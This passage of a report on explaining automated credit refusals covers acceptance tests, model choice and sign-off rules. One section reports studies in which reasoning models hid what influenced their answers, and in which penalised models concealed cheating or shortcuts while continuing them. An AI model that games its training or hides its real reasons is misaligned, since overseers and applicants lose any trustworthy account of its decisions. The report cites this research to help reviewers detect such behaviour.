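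Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German credit dataset. In a constructed example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost the whole contribution from one factor to another. An examiner who suspects manipulation can't prove that a different choice would have been correct. She also can't check the explanations unless she can query the model, and Bordt and colleagues say that if she can, she should test it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations.

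Later work supports parts of this. In an example from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a company selects counterfactuals by one rule and tells the auditor that it used another. A check of the first ten cases finds no discrepancies, but a check of 100 finds eight. At a rate of 8%, a random check of ten would miss the practice about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that a company can disguise an unfair model, even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and never inspects the model.

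In a partial reply, Shanklin and colleagues accept that several measures of faithfulness are legitimate, but argue that what an explanation is used for narrows the choice. In US credit, the form of the letter, the rules on its content and the purposes of disclosure rule out some measures but leave others open. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) addresses a different objection, that an explanation completely faithful to a model would have to be the model itself. It does little to answer Bordt and colleagues, who had already treated medicine as largely a separate case because developers and users there share a goal.

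Bordt and colleagues make a convincing case against using a lender's explanations to look for discrimination, and against letting the lender choose an explanation method after seeing the results. Their argument is weaker when applied to refusal letters in general. An applicant can't query the model, so the letter gives her information she wouldn't otherwise have, and a reason such as "two missed payments" helps her catch a false entry whatever method selected it. A lender that fixes its method and reference group in advance also has much less freedom to manipulate the explanations. It could still have picked the most convenient option at the start, so a reviewer should measure how much the choice matters.

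### Reasons written by a language model

Some lenders may ask a language model to assess a file and write down its reasons. There are then no calculated contributions to compare the text with, as there are when a model only turns those contributions into a letter. The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, may leave out what decided the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

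*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. Researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was typically longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

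Training can make the omissions worse. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide its intention and often went on cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A lender that trains a model to stop citing an applicant's postcode may likewise get decisions that still depend on postcodes, with rationales that never mention them.

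Reviewers can adapt the hint experiment to credit decisions. A reviewer changes one item in a file, such as the address or a gap in employment, and runs both versions several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the change regularly alters the decision but the rationale rarely mentions the item, the rationale fails the test. The test can expose only omissions that the reviewer thought to look for, and nobody can try every possible influence, so passing it doesn't show that a rationale is complete.

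Newer interpretability methods look inside the model instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps behind individual answers, then suppressed some of those steps to see whether the answer changed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model described the standard school method of carrying the one when asked how it had done the sum.

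For a single credit decision, such a trace could reveal an influence that the rationale omits and no reviewer thought to test. But Lindsey and colleagues used a simplified substitute for the model and got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A clear trace could therefore be good evidence that a rationale is false, but failing to find one would be poor evidence that the rationale is true.

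### Asking people to use the explanation

Reasons can pass every technical test and still be of no use to the person who receives them. Asking readers whether they found a letter clear or trustworthy doesn't show whether its reasons were useful to them. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) found that explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

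Explanations can also make people worse at spotting mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021), people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

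The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment showed that an explanation can help people catch false data but fail to help them challenge poor reasoning, so a lender has to test each task separately. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes three purposes of an explanation: justifying the use of the model, showing people what to do next time (recourse), and letting them contest the decision already made. If a reader can work out from the lender's letter that she should reduce her debt, that shows only that the letter supports recourse.

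The sample standard given earlier required at least 85 of 100 test readers to notice a false entry. The lender gives each reader a short description of an applicant who has missed one payment, then a letter that lists two missed payments. Readers then say what, if anything, is wrong in the letter. Only those who identify the number of missed payments as wrong count as successes.

Another 100 readers, assigned at random, receive an accurate letter. If 30 of them also report an error, the letter is making people suspicious without helping them find the fault. A result of 85 out of 100 also leaves some doubt, because the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 91%. The trial is probably easier than real life, because test readers have the true facts in front of them, while applicants may not remember how many payments they missed.

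### A worked acceptance test

The lender now adds a stability limit to its standard. Before drawing any sample, it decides that swapping one defensible reference group for another may change the first reason in at most 10% of refusals. The two groups are 50 randomly chosen applicants who narrowly passed and the 50 narrowly passing applicants most similar to the refused applicant.

A reviewer draws 200 refusals at random and calculates the reasons twice for each, keeping the model, the inputs and the method the same. The first reason changes in 30 cases, or 15%. With *p* = 0.15, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the rate among all the lender's refusals:

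[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 10.7% to 20.6%

The whole interval, about 11% to 21%, lies above the limit, so the system fails and the lender can't blame an unlucky sample. If the lender refuses 12,000 people a year, the first reason given in roughly 1,300 to 2,500 of the letters depends on the choice of group.

Other results would have been less clear, so the lender has to decide beforehand how to treat them.

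| Changes in 200 refusals | What the 95% interval shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | The rate is below 10% | Pass |
| 12 to 28 | The rate could be on either side of 10% | No pass yet; draw one larger sample, of a size fixed in advance |
| 29 or more | The rate is above 10% | Fail |

The reviewer should also repeat the calculation with a new random sample for the first group. If the new sample alone changes the first reason in 20 of the 200 refusals, much of the instability comes from using only 50 people, which is too few for a stable comparison. If it changes only three or four, the main cause is the difference between the two kinds of group.

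Failing this test doesn't make 15% of the letters false, because each list of reasons may be accurate for its own comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice between such groups as a policy decision for the lender. When they made a similar swap in their simulation, the most common change in the main reason was from late payments to use of credit, in 11% of refusals, while the reverse happened in 5%. A reviewer could use a pattern like that to see which kind of error is likely to be missing from letters based on the lender's preferred group.

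Some of the 30 changes are also more serious than others. Suppose that in 18 of them the top two reasons trade places, so those applicants would still receive the same facts to check. In the other 12, the original first reason drops out of the letter, so an applicant whose file had an error in that factor might never learn of it. The lender may conclude that it should have set its limit on disappearing reasons, which occur in only 6% of the sample. It can write that limit into the next version of the standard and test it on a new sample, but this system still failed the limit in force when the reviewer drew the 200 files.

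## What to do when a sufficient explanation cannot be produced

A lender whose system fails an acceptance test has to change the model, change how it uses the model, or accept the weakness and manage it. Its options depend on whether the failed requirement comes from the law or from its own standard.

### Requirements that allow exceptions

A lender must give a refused applicant accurate reasons, however complex its model. If its refusal letters name factors that didn't count against the applicant, the lender has to correct the reasons or stop using that system to refuse people, even if the model predicts well.

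The 10% stability limit in the earlier example is different, because the lender set it and the letters affected may still be accurate. The lender can allow a temporary exception, provided it records the reason, the end date and who approved it.

Some requirements are of both kinds. For example, the lender may make an exception to its own limit on failed letters, but it must still correct each wrong letter.

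### Five choices, in order

The lender should try the choices that remove the problem before the one that only contains it.

| Choice | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Use a simpler model | It predicts nearly as well on the lender's own data, and its reasons pass the tests that the complex model failed |
| Narrow the use | The complex model predicts clearly better, and the lender has a use for it that requires no individual explanations |
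| Keep the complex model as a check on the simple one | It finds patterns the simple model misses, and it has no influence on individual decisions |
| Deploy with compensating controls | The reasons are accurate, the remaining weakness is small, the gain is large and proven, and the controls address that weakness |
| Do not deploy | The reasons are false or nobody can test them, or none of the other choices works |

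Before switching to a simpler model, the lender should run the test that the current model failed on the simpler one. The choice of reference group can change the main reason even in a three-factor additive score, so a simpler model's explanations may be just as unstable. A simpler model does remove one source of doubt, because the lender can calculate each factor's contribution exactly.

Limiting what a model is used for works best when its output doesn't decide anyone's application, for example when a lender estimates total losses on loans it has already made. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for the capital that banks must hold, in which supervisors could allow complex models only for certain exposures or set a stricter floor on the results.

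Suppose a lender tries to avoid explaining a neural network's refusals by using it only to give a second chance to applicants who fail a regression. Someone who fails both is refused partly because the network didn't approve her, so the network's factors arguably belong among the reasons for the refusal, and the lender still has to explain the network.

When the complex model is used only as a check, it scores every application but doesn't decide any of them. If the two models disagree, developers look for the pattern the simple one missed and add it to that model in a readable form. The 40-point penalty in the earlier example, for combining high debt with a short credit history, could have come from such a comparison. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes a technique that automates this. Small decision trees find useful thresholds and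 combinations, and a logistic regression gives each one a visible weight. But if an employee refuses an applicant because the complex model disagreed with the simple one, the complex model has become part of the decision.

Compensating controls have to match the weakness they are meant to address. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, better data governance, human oversight and circuit breakers, which stop a model automatically in extreme conditions. A circuit breaker that stops a lending model when defaults rise sharply protects the lender from losses, but it doesn't help an applicant whose letter explaining the decision is unreliable.

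A conservative buffer could make matters worse for applicants. A lender that lowered its threshold from 20% to 18% would refuse more people and send more unreliable letters. The *General Standards* in the model rules of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) accept buffers as a response to uncertainty but warn banks not to use them to hide defects. A better control would change the letter, for example by listing every factor that ranks high under either reference group.

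A lender can more easily decide not to deploy a model if it has something to fall back on. Without a usable older model, it will be under pressure to keep a faulty one running. CBUAE's *Model Governance* requires banks to be able to return to models they used before. It also requires a bank's model committee to consider, after each independent validation, whether to keep, adjust, recalibrate, replace or withdraw the model.

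### How much accuracy a simpler model gives up

Researchers often compare credit models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A difference of 0.01 is usually called a point.

Newer additive models are more flexible than logistic regression. They fit a separate curve for each factor and add up the results, so the effect of income, say, needn't follow a straight line. One, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small decision trees and can also model selected pairs of factors together.

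Schwartz and colleagues compared these models with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on loans from Lending Club, a former peer-to-peer platform. They trained the models on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison that included CatBoost, another tree-based method, and TabPFN-3, a neural network. TabPFN-3's developers train it in advance on large collections of tables. It then uses a lender's past loans as examples to make predictions without further training.

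| Test | Interpretable models (AUC) | Complex models (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, about 20% of loans default (Schwartz and colleagues) | Logistic regression 0.665; EBM 0.674 | XGBoost 0.669 |
| Six credit datasets, 15% default (Baesens and colleagues) | Logistic regression 0.716 | CatBoost 0.770; TabPFN-3 0.783 |
| The same six, 0.25% default | Logistic regression 0.689 | CatBoost 0.683; TabPFN-3 0.718 |
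| Nine credit datasets, cut to 750 records each | Logistic regression 0.673 | CatBoost 0.677; TabPFN-3 0.700 |

On the Lending Club data, the EBM did slightly better than XGBoost, and using more than ten factors brought no substantial improvement. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, so the half-point difference doesn't establish which is best. The results do suggest that using an interpretable model reduced performance little, if at all, on these loans.

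Logistic regression did much worse in the larger comparison. At a 15% default rate, it was 5.4 points behind CatBoost and 6.7 behind TabPFN-3. These gaps are roughly in line with an older benchmark of 41 methods cited in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), where combinations of models gained 3 to 5 points. In the larger comparison, the gap narrowed when defaults or records were scarce, although Baesens and colleagues created that scarcity by deleting records from larger datasets. Their 33 methods did not include an EBM, so the results show what a lender may lose by using a standard logistic regression, but not what it may lose by using interpretable models in general.

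TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 for logistic regression. A lender that refuses applicants with a default risk above 20% would need to recalibrate the model before using it.

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) also found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability in other tabular data. The main exception, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is data in which the result depends heavily on combinations of factors, where additive models lose accuracy. For example, when Koike (2026) tested an EBM on bicycle rentals in *BAM*, its typical error was about 100 without pairs of factors and 49 with them.

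A lender can't pick the best interpretable model by reputation either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and found no stable ranking. The characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which model would perform best, so the lender has to compare several on its own loans.

### Whether high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

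Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her argument depends on the premises that explanations computed afterwards can misrepresent the model and that an equally accurate interpretable model is usually available. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box and criticizes most developers for never trying to build an interpretable alternative.

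The tests of SHAP and LIME described earlier support the first premise. The credit results support the second reasonably well when the alternative is a good additive model, but less well when it is a standard logistic regression.

"Interpretable" models can be unreadable too. Koike shows that explainable boosting machines (EBMs) with pairs of factors can learn contours so irregular that an expert can't check them against common sense. Schwartz and colleagues built an EBM that treated people with high salaries and small loans as more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of real policy decisions that found no accuracy trade-off, but also that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

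These findings are a good reason to test whether people can use a simple model's explanations, but they don't strongly support choosing a complex model, because developers can see a fault in an additive model and remove it. Schwartz and colleagues found that including nine pairs of factors improved their EBM by at most 0.4%, so a lender could drop the strange pair with almost no loss in performance. Koike limited each pair to a single smooth hill or valley and still matched standard additive models on most datasets.

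Pérez-Cruz and colleagues object to a complete ban on complex models for another reason, arguing that it could stop banks from improving their risk management and customer service. Their proposal covers only supervisors' explainability standards, which supervisors could waive for a model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, if it falls only a little short of the standards and the bank adds safeguards. If the model could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank should also be ready to stop using it quickly.

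The disagreement is largely about facts. Rudin doubts that complex models are ever needed, while the case for waivers depends on some of them being clearly better. The lender asking for a waiver also chooses the simple model for the comparison. A carelessly built regression could score five points below the complex model and make a waiver look justified, when a good EBM would have matched it. A waiver should therefore require a comparison with the best interpretable model the lender can build.

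Others object that human decisions are often no better explained. A loan officer may say he refused an applicant because of her short credit history, without realizing that her address influenced him. If a lender rejects an imperfectly explained model and goes back to such officers, applicants may be worse off.

This objection is right that people shouldn't be held to an easier standard than models, and US credit law doesn't give them one. CBUAE's *Model Management Standards* count scoring by expert judgment as a model, so banks in the UAE can't avoid the rules on models by having people assign the scores. But a lender with a working scorecard can use that instead of a neural network or an officer's intuition. A faulty model also repeats its mistake in every similar case, while one officer's bad habit affects only the files that officer handles.

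The objection is strongest when no usable simple model exists. The lender could then give several officers files that differ only in the address, and compare how often the officers' stated reasons and the model's fail.

### Twenty defaults and 375 letters

Suppose 12,500 people apply for a loan and the lender would approve 10,000 of them with either of two models. With a regression, 500 of those loans default. With a neural network, 480 do. But the network's letters give an unreliable first reason in 15% of the 2,500 refusals, which affects 375 people. (All these figures are invented.)

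If "unreliable" means false, the lender can't use those letters, because reducing defaults doesn't justify violating applicants' legal rights. It would have to find an accurate way to produce the reasons or use the regression. "Unreliable" could instead mean that the first reason changes only when the lender swaps one defensible reference group for another, as in the failed acceptance test.

If each loan is $8,000 and the lender loses 60% of it in a default, preventing 20 defaults saves $96,000, or $256 for each person with an unreliable letter. Some applicants also gain, because both models approve the same number of people and the network therefore lends to 20 more who will repay.

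That gain may not be real. If the lender tried each model on a separate random group of 10,000 loans and saw 480 defaults with the network and 500 with the other model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 40 more defaults with the network to 80 fewer. The lender would need roughly 90,000 loans per model for the interval around a difference of this size to exclude zero. It could use fewer by testing both models on the same past applications, but it doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. One year's results would not show that the network is "unambiguously" better.

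The decision depends just as much on the alternatives. If the regression's first reason also changes in 12% of its refusals, the network produces only 75 more unreliable letters than the regression. If a well-built additive model prevents 14 of the 20 defaults, the network prevents six more, worth $28,800. In that case the lender should probably use the additive model, provided its reasons pass the same tests.

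If the network still has a clear advantage, the decision depends on whether the lender can fix the letters. It can find the 375 affected letters before sending them by calculating the reasons against both reference groups. In the acceptance test, 18 of the 30 changes only swapped the top two reasons. At the same rate, 225 of the 375 people would still see the same facts, and the other 150 would be missing one. The lender could add the missing factor to those 150 letters as another figure to check, which should cost far less than $256 each. If 5% of the 150 had an error in that factor, seven or eight people would have a chance to catch it.

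Using the network would be defensible with that repair and an end date for the exception. It would be harder to justify if the lender couldn't tell which letters were unreliable, because staff would have to check all 2,500 and the savings would cover only about $38 per letter.

### When a vendor withholds how its model works

A lender that buys its model may be unable to run these comparisons. Under Article 4.7.4 of CBUAE's standards, the UAE rule mentioned earlier, a bought-in model is unfit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. The rule exists because a bank is responsible for everything its models produce, even when somebody else built them, and so has to know what it is using. Gulf News' *8 ways new AI rules will change how you bank* reports that banks remain responsible for vendors' systems under the central bank's further guidance on AI, issued in February 2026.

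The article refers to the vendor's method, which leaves some room for interpretation. A bank might understand how tree-based models work, and show that they suit its borrowers, without being able to trace one person's score. The UAE rules also restrict models that a vendor has already fitted to outside data. A bank may use such a model long term only if it can't collect enough data of its own, as with a very small portfolio. A bank whose staff lack the skills to manage a complex model should simplify or replace it.

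The strict rule protects banks from depending on something they can't check, but it could exclude useful products, especially for small lenders. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, where supervisors are more flexible, a bank may rely more on testing how the output responds to changes in the inputs and on comparing the model with others.

For loan refusals, the lender could apply a narrower test than full understanding and ask whether it can produce and check the reasons itself. It would need the vendor to provide:

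- a list of every factor the model uses;
- the ability to score altered records;
- a fixed version of the model, kept available for later disputes;
- notice before any change.

With these, the lender can calculate contributions against its own reference group without seeing the vendor's code. If the vendor supplies only a score and a few standard reasons, the lender has to trust that they are accurate, even though it must answer for them. In that case, it should look for another supplier or avoid using the score to refuse applicants.

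Models such as TabPFN-3 make record-keeping harder. Each prediction depends on both the vendor's model and the past loans the lender supplies as examples, so the lender has to store both to reproduce a refusal. Baesens and colleagues warn that a vendor's update can change predictions even when the lender hasn't redeveloped anything. They suggest that institutions could share some evidence about a widely used model's general behaviour, but each would still have to test the model on its own borrowers.

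### Letting a language model read and a rule decide

Most firms can't afford to build their own large language models, so they depend on vendors that often reveal little about how the models were trained, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out. A lender can avoid having to explain a language model's judgment by using it only to read documents. The model extracts figures such as income and monthly repayments, and a scorecard that people can inspect makes the decision.

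The language model can still make mistakes, but they now appear as wrong figures, which applicants can easily notice. Suppose a payslip shows $1,500 for two weeks' work, or $39,000 a year, and the model records it as monthly pay, giving an income of $18,000 a year. In the three-factor score used earlier, this error lowers the applicant's score by 42 points, not counting the effect of a higher debt ratio. She can see the error at once if her letter includes the sentence "Your income is $18,000 a year, according to your payslip." The lender could catch many such errors before sending the letter by extracting each figure twice and having an employee check the relevant part of the document when the results differ.

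The design works only if the model extracts facts. Suppose it also labels applicants as having "unstable employment", and the scorecard deducts 50 points for that label. The scorecard is still easy to read, but the language model is again making the important judgment. A letter that gives "unstable employment" as the reason would describe the scorecard accurately without telling the applicant why she received the label. The lender should restrict the model to values that an employee could confirm by looking at the document. It should also test whether changing only the name or address on a document changes any of those values.

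## Who signs inside the organisation

Nobody at a lender can vouch for everything in a refusal letter. The developer knows how the software ranks the factors but may not know that Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the 45% rule. The lawyer knows the regulation but can't tell whether missed payments raised an applicant's estimated risk. If both sign a single statement that "the explanations are sufficient", each may assume the other checked the difficult part.

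It is safer to split the approval into separate claims and give each one to the person who has the evidence for it.

| Who signs | Claim | Evidence they need | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner, such as the head of consumer lending | Using this model for these loans is justified | A comparison with the best interpretable model; a list of permitted uses | Whether the reasons are accurate |
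| Developer | The documents describe how the system produces its reasons | Code, settings, model version, reference group, known weaknesses | Whether the method is good enough |
| Independent validator | The reasons passed, or failed, each test in the standard | Their own recalculations and samples | Whether the lender should go ahead |
| Legal or compliance officer | The notice meets the legal duty, provided the reasons are accurate | The final wording, with real letters and the records behind them | Whether the reasons are accurate |
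| Accountable executive | The remaining risk is acceptable | The four statements above and any open faults | Nothing, but this signature can't replace a missing one |

The lawyer's claim is conditional because a letter citing missed payments looks lawful on its own. The lawyer can tell whether it is wrong only by comparing it with the record of which rules applied. The review should therefore include letters for each way the lender can refuse someone: a policy rule, the score, or an employee's judgment.

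In its checklist for explaining AI decisions, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to make clear who is responsible for validating the system's explainability. A validator could approve the estimates of default from a lender's model without reading any of the letters that explain decisions to applicants, so the lender should also name someone to sign off the letters.

All five people approve a system against the written standard. Another body, such as the board's risk committee, should approve the standard itself before testing starts.

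### A sample sign-off record

Suppose the hypothetical lender wants to use the neural network that failed its stability test, and plans to fix the letters and set a date to stop using the network. The names and figures in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Refusal letters for personal loans up to $10,000. Network version 4.2, letter template 7, 20% threshold, 45% repayment rule. Reference group: 50 randomly chosen applicants who narrowly passed |
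| Standard | Version 3, approved by the board's risk committee on 7 September 2026 |
| Business owner | The network predicts clearly better than our best additive model on the same past applications. *L. Ortiz, head of consumer lending, 2 November* |
| Developer | File 4.2 describes the method and all its settings. Known weakness: close rankings can change with the reference group. *T. Brandt, lead developer, 4 November* |
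| Validator | Rules and values: no mismatches. Main factors: 1 failed letter in 473 (limit 1). Readers who noticed a planted error: 88 of 100 (minimum 85). Stability: first reason changed in 30 of 200 refusals, or 15% (limit 10%). **Failed on stability.** *R. Mehta, model validation, 18 November* |
| Legal | The letters meet US credit law as of today, provided the reasons are accurate. The stability limit is our own and not a legal requirement. *J. Cole, compliance counsel, 20 November* |
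| Exception | Letters will also show any figure that ranks among the main reasons under the second reference group. The reader trial used this longer letter |
| Executive | Remaining instability accepted on these terms. *D. Ahmed, chief risk officer, 24 November* |
| Approval ends | 31 March 2027, or at once if any item in the first row changes. Fallback: regression version 9 |

Mehta signed even though the system failed, because the validator signs only to confirm the test results. Nobody needs to persuade Mehta to change a fail to a pass. Ahmed, whose name is next to the exception, is responsible for the decision to go ahead. The record also includes a fallback so that the exception can end in March.

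### Who can block deployment

Each of the first four signatories can block the launch by withholding their claim. The executive can also block it even if every test has passed, for instance because the lender already depends on too many complex models.

The executive should have much less power to overrule the others, because exceptions can be made only to the lender's own limits. A finding that the reasons are false or that the notice is unlawful stops the launch.

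Vetoes can also do harm, because a validator who fears blame might hold up a better model for months while the old one keeps wrongly refusing applicants. Anyone who blocks a launch should therefore have to cite the unmet requirement and the evidence in writing within a fixed time, say ten working days. A business owner who disagrees could ask a second validator to repeat the test, but should not be able to have the original finding deleted.

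After the launch, the validator and the compliance officer should each be able to suspend the system without calling a meeting. During a suspension, the lender can't just hold back the letters, because Regulation B requires it to notify applicants within 30 days. It would have to switch to the fallback model and rescore the waiting applications.

A lender with 15 employees won't have five suitable people. One person could be both business owner and executive, in which case someone else, such as a non-executive director, should decide on exceptions. The lender could also hire an outside lawyer and validator. The Federal Reserve accepts outside help with model risk as long as the bank oversees the work. The developer should never also be the validator.

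### Effective challenge

A validator's veto only helps if the validator has the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to get it fixed. Bank supervisors call this "effective challenge". In the Federal Reserve guidance, it means critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risk and bring about changes throughout its life.

The validator needs to understand explanations as well as credit models. An experienced credit modeller may not know that changing the reference group can change the main reason for a refusal, as it did for a third of refusals in one simulation. The lender can test the validator's expertise by planting a fault in a system, such as letters that ignore the policy rules, and seeing whether the validator finds it.

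The validator has to be independent enough to stay objective. Someone who helped choose the reference group will find it hard to criticise that choice, even if they no longer work for the development team. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason not to delay it.

Standing means having enough influence to make others change the model, and the files contain evidence of it. Suppose a validator has reviewed 40 models and never required a change. If one model in ten needed a change, the chance that none of the 40 did would be only about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). The developers may have fixed faults informally before each review, so the lender should read the early drafts before concluding that the validator lacks standing.

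A reviewer needs expertise, independence and standing. The chief data scientist who designed the network has expertise and standing, but is reviewing their own work. A board member may have independence and standing, but be unable to tell a sound chart of contributions from a meaningless one. An outside academic could identify every fault correctly but lack the standing to get any of them fixed.

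### The US guidance of April 2026

For 15 years, US banks based their approach to effective challenge on SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued in April 2011. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on complex risk models without enough independent challenge.

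On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with new guidance, called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", according to Orrick. The guidance covered separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers in detail, and set out duties for boards and senior managers. SR 26-2 drops most of this detail. It mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to organisational structure.

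That is partly reasonable, because a separate validation department can still do superficial work. But an outsider can check a reporting line in minutes, while judging rigour requires reading the validation. A bank that uses the new freedom to merge its teams should keep more evidence of what its validators found and what changed as a result.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. It isn't enforceable, so supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Any lender that sends false reasons has broken Regulation B, whatever its size and whether or not it is a bank.

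Examiners have also kept asking about AI. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks hard questions. Smaller banks often answer to state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners.

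SR 26-2 also affects what evidence the validator can offer. The Federal Reserve says that for some models, interpretability measures may be more practical than assessing the theory behind the design. For example, a validator could use SHAP values to see whether a network relies heavily on postcodes. This would be much stronger evidence about the model's soundness than about the letters, so the validator should record what each measure was supposed to show.

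### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. If a lender uses a language model to read payslips and a scorecard to decide, the guidance would therefore cover only the scorecard, even though a misread payslip can lead the lender to reject an application. The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

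That request was still only a plan in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), a law firm's note from May. It doesn't appear in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, or in the OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026), which run to 4 December. A joint request would normally appear in both, so the agencies had probably not issued it by then. (They did request comments in September on proposed guidance about outside suppliers.)

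In the meantime, the OCC has given its examiners a framework, which it announced on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems.

The OCC framework's guidance on approvals resembles the division above. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, require approval at important stages, and reassess a system after a material change. These steps are optional, because the framework sets no expectations for banks.

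The OCC also suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. By that measure, the payslip reader needs a full set of signatures, even though it only extracts figures.

The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI. A footnote records that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content, but gives no name or role. A lender's sign-off record should be more specific.

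### Named people in the UK, California and the EU

The UK attaches responsibility to individuals by law. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since December 2019. A firm must set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If it breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager, but has to show that they failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. (The government and the regulators proposed changes to simplify the regime in July 2025, so firms should check the current details.)

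The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for their model risk framework. This expectation is part of its model risk principles, which took effect in May 2024 and cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways of reducing the remaining risk. The principles apply only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, so many consumer lenders fall outside them but still have senior managers under the wider regime.

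A UK senior manager will need to show what steps they took if the letters turn out to be wrong, but doesn't guarantee that each letter is right. A record with test results, a known weakness and an end date would help the manager far more than the word "approved" in the minutes.

California's privacy regulations require a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions to carry out a risk assessment, and later to send the state's privacy agency information about its assessments. A member of the executive management team must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business carried out the assessments and that the information is correct. That executive must be directly responsible for compliance with the risk assessment rules and know enough about the assessments to provide accurate information. The first submissions, covering 2026 and 2027, are due by 1 April 2028.

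The knowledge requirement is worth copying because it stops a business from choosing whichever executive is willing to sign. But the attestation is narrow. An executive could truthfully attest that the business assessed its hiring software even if the software's explanations were poor. The attestation will also matter more to employers than to lenders because of the exemptions for loan data.

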